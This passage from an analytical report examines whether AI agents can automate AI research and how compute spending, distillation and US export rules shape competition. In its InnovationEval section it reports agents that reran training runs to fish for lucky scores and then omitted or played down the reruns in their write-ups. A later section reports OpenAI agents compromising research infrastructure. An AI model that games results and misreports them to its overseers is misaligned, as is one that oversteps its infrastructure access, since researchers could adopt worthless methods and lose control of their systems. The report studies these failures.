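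Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, then presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded uncreatively to problems in the research design. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
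- They did not backtrack far enough. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed course again, with more than four days left.
- They managed their resources poorly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

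The agents' poor response to criticism is the most interesting failure, because the AI reviews had raised many of the graders' main objections. The reviews mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the reward signal for training better researchers. But both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether these reviewers recognise good work or simply reject everything.

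### How far to trust two rejections

The evidence comes from five runs on two papers. Two were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off, two were the main runs, and one repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. The repeat partly answers the objection that OpenClaw caused the failures, since Sol also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. Sol did find real data to test its alarm on, and it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days instead of underspending. Still, two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed said the scaffold might explain a failed run.

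Kirgis and colleagues are open about their leanings. Some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and one member co-wrote the original alarm paper. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the evaluation. However, the team collected predictions beforehand and released its reviews, along with the logs for cases where the original paper was already public.

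A small bias would hardly lower an acceptable paper's score to a 1 or a 2, so the rejections are probably sound. The reason the agents failed is less certain. Some of the co-authors think the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on an early conclusion, rather than lacked creativity. The cause matters for forecasting because better training or a better scaffold might fix some of these faults sooner than others.

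### Matching a method the models had never seen

Shadow evaluations depend on graders' opinions, whereas InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, uses a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which asked agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had seen the SDPO paper.

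Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for about four months, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO makes over the existing method, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only gains within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

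Both agents overstated their results. Once they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky scores. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left its reruns out. A team without an expert to check the logs could have adopted a worthless method.

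In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. The most likely explanation is that these agents had no single score to raise. If so, cheating may be worst on tasks with measurable results, which agents otherwise handle better than other tasks.

InnovationEval has so far covered only one human invention, which might be unusually hard to match. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's score understates what the underlying model could do, but the limits would not explain Sol's result.

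### When the agent already knows the idea

While Epoch AI was finishing this work, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO, but stopped after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original.

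If the agents had lacked only the idea, supplying it should have closed most of the gap, so their execution also fell short. Execution involves more than writing code that runs without errors. Someone also has to find the settings under which a method works and notice when a disappointing score comes from a faulty implementation. This finding is therefore consistent with the shadow evaluations, where the agents handled all the engineering.

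Fable 5.1's decision to give up is a good example. A researcher who knows that a published method has worked for others will suspect their own code after a few bad runs, but Fable 5.1 seems to have accepted the bad results. Knowing when to distrust a result is one of the skills that supposedly sets a frontier lab apart, and the outcome of what looked like an engineering job depended on it here. The finding is therefore evidence that craft is scarce, and against the view that labs depend on a few brilliant ideas. The evidence would be stronger if a human team had tried to reproduce SDPO from the same text with the same budget.

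An older benchmark, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It uses five well-regarded papers from 2025, keeping their data, scoring programs and comparison methods but removing the new method each paper introduced. An agent running GPT-5 had to invent a replacement. It beat the best comparison method in only one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the paper's own method, so the agent could do the task, but very unreliably.

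Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried giving the agent a short description of the missing idea. On a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, the agent scored 83% of the published result with this hint, up from 49% in the best of three runs without it. On the other four tasks, the agent did no better with the hint than in its best run without it. In one of these, its plan described the method correctly, but its program never generated the artificial training data the method depended on. The comparison is slightly biased against the hint because it uses the best of the three runs without it.

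The agents' own ideas were very similar. On a task about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, more than 20 runs used the same basic method under different names. Running more copies of such an agent therefore tests one idea many times. *InnovatorBench*, a separate set of 20 research tasks, also found agents impatient, bad at managing resources and too reliant on templates. The models in ResearchGym were GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so its scores are out of date, but the failures resemble those that Kirgis and colleagues found in much newer models.

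### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement separately from engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

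The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even 60% is not clearly better than chance, because random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score within ten percentage points of 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so being good at that kind of work does not seem to make a model more likely to agree with these researchers.

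However, nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which turned out better, so a choice that matches the researchers' could still be wrong. Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before their discussions, by the benchmark's estimate. This suggests that reliable taste is rare among people too, or that much of it comes from discussing ideas with a colleague.

Agents have done better on a different measurement. Wenbo reports in *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* that Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in real research sessions with the one the researcher had chosen. Claude Opus 4.7's step was rated better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Choosing the next step in an ongoing project is mostly tactical taste, while choosing between whole proposals is closer to strategic taste. Agents may be acquiring tactical taste first. It is easier to learn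 by practice because the result of a single step often arrives within hours.

### Twenty-eight researchers and a thirty-minute test

The best evidence against the view that judgement will stay scarce comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Every method got about half an hour of training on one chip. Separate software then scored each method on several benchmarks and rejected any that damaged the model's general abilities.

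The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. In a further test, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

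These researchers were at a large disadvantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They had to submit an idea without seeing it run, so they could not correct a bad setting and try again. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on general abilities. The agents in this study therefore had to beat people's untested first attempts, whereas those in InnovationEval had to match SDPO, a finished method whose inventors had been free to experiment.

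The agents also had many more tries, producing about 150 scored methods, whereas the researchers submitted about four ideas per fault. If the two groups' ideas were equally good and each idea's score were a random draw from the same range, the agents would have the top score on any one fault about 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. So the agents' top scores on all seven faults do not establish that they had better ideas than the researchers.

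That may not matter for the talent barrier. Half an hour on one chip costs about $1.50 at an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, so 150 tries cost roughly $225 plus the model calls. A newcomer with this kind of problem can afford to replace good judgement with many attempts. For this to work, the problem needs a checkable score, cheap tests and a starting point that known methods can still improve. Chen and colleagues started from models that nobody had specially trained against the fault, so familiar techniques could probably help. InnovationEval also had a checkable score, but its starting point was already a strong method.

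People still chose what to measure, and that choice mattered a great deal. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other tests of the same fault. The methods did carry over when the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks together, which the researchers had chosen and validated. Some of the judgement had therefore moved from finding the method to designing the score.

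### Recipes that nobody publishes

A newcomer with excellent judgement would still lack what a frontier lab has already learned. Some of this knowledge is deliberately kept secret. A blend of training data or a rule for setting the learning rate may fit on a single page, so one leaked document could reveal it. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it would struggle to write it down. An engineer who has managed many large training runs may sense how far to roll back an unstable one without being able to give a rule. People usually pick up this kind of knowledge by working alongside someone who has it.

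Agents trained on public text will have seen neither kind unless someone published it. InnovationEval gives a rough idea of how much this matters. GPT-6 Astra, which could draw on the SDPO paper after it became public, scored better than the models that had never seen it, though Astra was also a newer model. Outsiders' agents can't draw on a recipe that stays inside a lab. Even with the full paper, Fable 5 did not match the original result, so the written recipe appears to leave out part of what its inventors knew.

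A lab can give its own agents the unpublished know-how it keeps from outsiders. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an example in which an OpenAI researcher gave Sol a loosely specified request to post-train another OpenAI model. Sol had to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the run and check that it was working. Kathy Shi of OpenAI said this work might once have occupied a team of senior researchers.

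If Sol could find the right configurations, people at OpenAI had presumably already worked them out and kept them in the company's files. A newcomer could give the same model the same instructions but would have no such files to search. Outsiders also learn little about how the work was done. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, its public safety report on these models, does not mention Sol's part in training Luna.

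One reply is that agents can rediscover recipes by trial and error. How well this works depends on the cost of each trial and on how the parts of the recipe interact. If a recipe has ten yes-or-no choices, and each helps or hurts regardless of the others, one starting run and one more to test each choice are enough to set them all. If every choice can change the effect of every other, finding the best combination could take up to 1,024 runs. That would cost about $1,500 at $1.50 a run, which almost any team could afford, but about $1 billion at $1 million a run.

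Trial and error should therefore uncover recipes that work the same way in small models as in large ones. It helps much less with problems that appear only at scale, like the loss spikes that affected the largest K2 model far more than most of the smaller ones. With such problems, a good researcher saves money by guessing which choices interact and testing only those. On this reply, judgement is still valuable, and more so as experiments get more expensive.

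Another reply is that a follower may not need new ideas. A team trying to rebuild last year's leading model knows that it can be done, and can copy the innovations that others have published since. It can also use the original code where the inventors have released it, which should be easier than working from a paper. This seems right for most of the work of following, but a team that wants to catch up with the current leader would also need whatever the leader has found and not published.

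### How quickly agents may acquire judgement

Defenders of this view worry most about the objection that models keep improving, sometimes within months of a discouraging result. Kirgis and colleagues supported their diagnosis with an Epoch AI experiment in which Opus 4.8 and other models did not improve at a complex board game, even after 30 attempts with notes on what they had learned. Ou has since reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 improved substantially over ten games.

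Models are also getting better at detecting when a result is unreliable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which models had to make estimates with a physics simulator that left out some real physics. Only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings, by checking where the simulator was accurate and adjusting their estimates to match. Older models and open-weight ones failed. The simulator in this experiment was always flawed, whereas a researcher with a surprising result does not know whether anything is wrong.

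Labs may find judgement harder to train than coding, because no program can determine which of two research plans is better. A benchmark such as TASTE could supply a training reward. But one of its authors wrote in the paper's online discussion that it is unclear how well training on one hard-to-check task carries over to others, and that models would already be much stronger if this were easy. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, which is consistent with that doubt, though 92 pairs are too few to rule out moderate skill.

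Faster discovery would be the most convincing sign that judgement was becoming less scarce. In August, METR (2026) examined the record of improvements on seven problems in algorithmic efficiency, including training a small language model quickly and playing chess by computer, and found no clear acceleration. Because progress on these problems is easy to measure, the finding counts against the expectation that agents will make engineering expertise less scarce. It predates the strongest models of the autumn, but those models still fall short in everyday work. In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

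## The view that computing power decides who can compete

A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a thousand of them would cost $350 million a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year, growing fourfold annually, so those salaries would equal less than 1% of it. The most sought-after researchers earn far more, and a newcomer may be unable to hire them at any salary. But even if the thousand researchers earned an average of $3.5 million each, they would cost $3.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends on compute.

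On this view, computing power has always been a bigger barrier than talent. Even if agents replaced every engineer, a newcomer would save only a small part of the cost of competing, and few newcomers could pay the rest.

### How much of a lead comes from compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of methods only one company has, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. At the frontier, higher training compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Across models in general, company-specific effects accounted for 14–18%.

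The companies with the most chips have also hired many of the best researchers, so anyone comparing finished models may credit compute with some of what those researchers achieved. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among smaller models away from the frontier, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. A newcomer that wants to equal the best current model therefore needs compute above all, but one that wants to rebuild an older, smaller model could waste most of its budget if it lacks good training methods.

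### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. Epoch AI asks whether labs with so much less compute can make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. They could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models.

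For each route, Epoch AI checks whether it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. If a new method doubles what every lab gets from its chips, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute still gets only a tenth as much.

Much of the gap is in experiment compute. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI noted press reports suggesting that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI also found that final runs take only a small share of the research compute budget at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The split may be less lopsided when measured in calculations rather than dollars, because chips spend more time idle during experiments.

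The cost of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of competing. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* repeats the well-known figure of about $6 million for training R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but that figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.

### Inventing better methods

Only invention could put a poorer lab ahead, because the other two routes at best let it catch up with the leaders. Scarcity plausibly helps a lab invent. A lab short of chips has to use them efficiently, and it can try risky designs because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, which other labs adopted.

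Epoch AI nonetheless expects the richer labs to invent faster. They can test more ideas, and at the scale where the ideas have to work. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the leaders most. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

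The historical record also supports this view, since the Transformer and the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came from Google and OpenAI. But Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute. If they didn't, the record partly reflects where talented people chose to work.

### Copying what the leaders found

Epoch AI's best example of copying is the copying of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or how it was trained, because the full paper came out on the same day as RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with about 90% for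 AlphaFold 2.

RoseTTAFold is good evidence that a small expert team can rebuild a breakthrough from a rough description, but much weaker evidence about a team short of chips. The academics who built it had all the compute they needed, so they overcame only the talent barrier. Training took four weeks on 64 chips, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly half of what AlphaFold 2 used. Epoch AI's guess for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is nearly 30,000 times RoseTTAFold's total.

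Reasoning models are a closer parallel. Several labs released their own within months of o1, and DeepSeek's R1 may have used only a tenth of o1's compute, though the estimate for o1's compute is speculative. However, rich labs copy too, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. That is hearsay, but a lab with idle chips and experienced staff should be able to move that quickly.

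Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Copying hasn't spared the followers much research either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that copying doesn't favour poorer labs by enough to offset a tenfold gap.

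### Training on the leaders' output

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

How much compute distillation saves depends on what the follower wants its model to do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from another Chinese company, Alibaba. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more pre-training compute to match these models on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and at least hundreds of times more to match them on MATH (competition-style problems). Epoch AI distrusts such large savings on single benchmarks and looks for models that perform well across many. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other techniques contributed to that result, so distillation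 accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Overall, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold.

If the true factor were five, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with half as much as the leader. That would be a large gain from little data. DeepSeek's own distillation used about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, judging by the number of exchanges Anthropic accused it of making.

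Small models can absorb only so much, however, as the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models show:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

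The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME, so MATH alone overstates how much of R1's ability the model kept. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. The leaders can withhold their best models, and a follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model learns to reason across many environments partly from its own mistakes.

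Epoch AI's test also applies to agents. Agents favour newcomers in one respect, because a team with no specialists gains more from its first expert agent than a lab with hundreds of experts does. But the richer lab can run more agents and give them more chips to experiment on, so most of the tenfold gap remains unless extra labour can substitute for chips.

### Why cheap models might catch up anyway

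Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, agree that compute drives performance but expect money to matter less and less, because each extra unit of compute improves a model by less than the one before. They therefore argue that "meek" models, trained on a small fixed budget, will eventually perform nearly as well as the best models.

Their argument starts from a standard formula for the loss of a well-trained model:

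loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is the number of calculations used in training. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute cuts the remainder by about 30%.

Now suppose that two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ calculations. Every year hardware gets 1.4 times better and algorithms 2.8 times better, so both developers get 3.92 times as much useful training from each dollar. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. These assumptions give the following results:

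| Year | Leader's budget | Loss on a fixed $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks. Murray puts the peak at roughly five years, and an older version of the loss formula gives a peak at about ten. The leader can't keep increasing its spending for 20 years, since by then it would be spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year. But the gap would still shrink if the leader's budget stopped growing, because both developers would keep benefiting from better hardware and algorithms.

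The more doubtful assumption is that both developers get the better algorithms. If the leader kept every algorithmic improvement to itself and the follower gained only from hardware, the same formula would give a gap of 0.49 in year ten instead of 0.09. A year later, the MIT group replied in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the models still converge in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but that could take decades. The case for cheap models thus depends on know-how spreading, and agents that helped outsiders rediscover methods would strengthen that case.

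Gundlach and colleagues also doubt whether their model applies to newer training methods. It assumes that all developers train their AI systems to predict the same body of human text, from which only a limited amount can be learned. With reinforcement learning and machine-written data, a richer lab can train on different and harder material, so its system may not run into the same limit.

Their own data are mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had sharply narrowed their gap with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. But when they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. Epoch AI found that frontier abilities reach models small enough for a personal computer in under a year. However, a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to make, and its maker may have distilled it from a much larger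 one. Cheaper and smaller models with these abilities help users, but they are weaker evidence that newcomers can train a model themselves.

### What a smaller gap is worth

In the table, the fixed-budget developer's loss in year ten is about the same as the leader's in year five. On these assumptions, it takes about twice as long as the leader to reach any given loss, so it falls further behind in years even as the gap in loss narrows. A team that hoped to stay only two years behind the frontier would have to keep raising its budget.

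According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well at hacking tasks in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the formula is right, Z.ai could not have stayed that close on a fixed budget.

Fogelson and colleagues show that even the claim that models are converging depends on how their performance is measured. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and a single mistake ruins the job. On a ten-step job, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, a modest difference. But the first model can finish jobs of up to 69 steps half the time, while the second can finish jobs of up to 693. Customers with long jobs would therefore pay a great deal for the better model, even though those with short jobs would hardly notice the difference.

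In general, if two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap shrinks to nothing only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, given some conditions on the shape of the curve. Log(log C) grows extremely slowly, rising only from 3.8 to 4.1 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶. METR's time horizon has no ceiling and seems to grow much faster than this, so the leader stays ahead on that measure.

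For catastrophic risk, the size of the lead may matter less than whether other developers reach a fixed threshold, such as a model that can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. Fogelson and colleagues infer that compute restrictions would delay those developers but not stop them permanently.

### Renting chips at the end of 2026

A newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them, and the frontier labs have not bought them all. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. The difficulty is the rental price. An Nvidia B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

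At that price, $100 million rents about 1,600 chips for a year. If each performed 800 trillion calculations a second, they could complete one training run of the size that Epoch AI guesses for o1, a 2024 model, with nothing left over for experiments. Algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, so the same result should take about an eighth of the compute two years later, or roughly $13 million. Many companies could afford that, provided they know the better methods, but they couldn't afford to compete with the current leaders. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have rented about 635,000 B300s around the clock.

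Chinese companies face a legal limit as well. Many had rented American chips in other countries because the United States restricts shipments to China. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, released a rule to stop this workaround. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

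The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across all of a provider's linked sites. At 400 trillion calculations a second each, that many chips would need about five months to perform the amount of computation in Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and more than four years for its guess for o1. A Chinese company could therefore train a useful model below the limit, but not one near the frontier. It might also get more compute legally, because under a Federal Register rule from January 2026, the US government considers some direct sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case.

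The Beijing company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was strong enough to start an American debate in July about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Reuters reporting. People familiar with the company told reporters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute.

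If that happens, it will be unusually direct evidence that compute matters, because Moonshot would have the same researchers and far fewer chips. So far it is only a worst-case forecast from unnamed people, and it is a forecast of delay, not of Moonshot dropping out.

Z.ai's troubles are harder to attribute to chips. It missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, but the rule had barely taken effect by then. The Business Times reports that, according to one person familiar with the matter, American labs' safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and the rule could now push the release into 2027. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which it says performs like models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, better design has made up for part of the chip shortage.

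Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. If that is the total gap, it is only a few months more than GLM-5.3's lag on hacking tasks in October. A new team with the same chips as the Chinese companies but without their experience would probably be further behind.

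## How much agents speed up work inside leading labs

Agents that score well on RE-Bench or MLE-Bench lower the talent barrier only if they also speed up real research. People who expect agents to make expertise easy to get think the scores carry over to real work, while people who expect judgement to stay scarce think much of the gain disappears outside a test. The frontier labs are the best place to check, because their staff have the strongest agents and the most practice with them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of how its researchers use agents, and Anthropic let METR study the question from inside the company.

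### Three agent-days for every human day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of total agent running time, including that of agents started by other agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the hours people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the mid-August ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, often with several agents running at once.

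The ratio measures how long agents ran, which is a poor guide to what they achieved. An agent that succeeds usually works several times faster than a person, so an hour of its time can produce more than an hour of human work, but an hour spent on a failed attempt produces little or nothing of value. The ratio would also rise if researchers started more agents on the same problem and discarded most of the results.

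OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI says that its staff still set priorities and choose which results to pursue, but the small share of planning text is weak evidence that people keep these decisions for themselves. Most of Owen's interviewees said that planning took little time even when people did all of it, so it would probably be a small share of the text even if agents took it over completely.

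The most persuasive evidence in the September report is that OpenAI researchers began asking colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. The researchers presumably found help elsewhere, and they had no reason to exaggerate, as they might in a survey. Troubleshooting infrastructure is also hard for newcomers to learn, because research papers leave it out.

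Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute also grew a great deal over that period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

Agents can also slow research down. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. A count of agent-workdays doesn't include such delays.

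### How often the agents succeed

In November OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Its main result is that agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished these tasks without human help.

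A success rate on real work depends on who decides what counts as success. OpenAI explained its method in September, when it reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July:

1. OpenAI took the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents in their ordinary work.
2. It grouped them by the estimated time a person would need.
3. Another AI agent, acting as a classifier, looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and labelled it.
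4. OpenAI dropped every task whose outcome was uncertain. In its chart of the trend, it also dropped any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 150 tasks, of which 46 clearly succeed, 54 clearly fail and 50 have no clear outcome. The reported success rate, based on the 100 clear cases, is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably the well-specified ones, which agents handle best, so the true rate for all research work is more likely to be below the reported rate than above it.

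Researchers also choose what to delegate, which can distort the trend in success rates in either direction. If they learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. But if they grow to trust the agents and delegate harder tasks, the rate understates the improvement. OpenAI thinks delegation is moving towards higher-level and longer tasks. If so, the rise in success rates up to July understates how much the agents improved, although grouping tasks by length already removes part of this effect.

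The 46% is lower than test scores would suggest. A logistic curve through METR's two time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%) gives about 70% success on three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents in November ran on newer models, yet they finished fewer than half of the real tasks of that length.

Part of the loss may come from how the two organisations measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who may know the code well. If that knowledge makes someone three times as fast, a task estimated at three hours by OpenAI would count as nine hours for METR, and the same curve gives a success rate of about 54%. On that assumption, most of the difference disappears for a model like Opus 4.6. The remaining difference would be larger for the newer models OpenAI used, which presumably do better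 on METR's tasks.

### Monitoring runs and writing core code

The 46% average also covers large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks of training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

A check on a training run usually has a short answer that is easy to confirm, such as whether the loss is falling as it should, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time. Inference code has to produce correct results, run fast on particular chips and fit into a large private codebase, and a mistake in any of these can ruin the whole job. This is only a likely explanation, but it matches METR's earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

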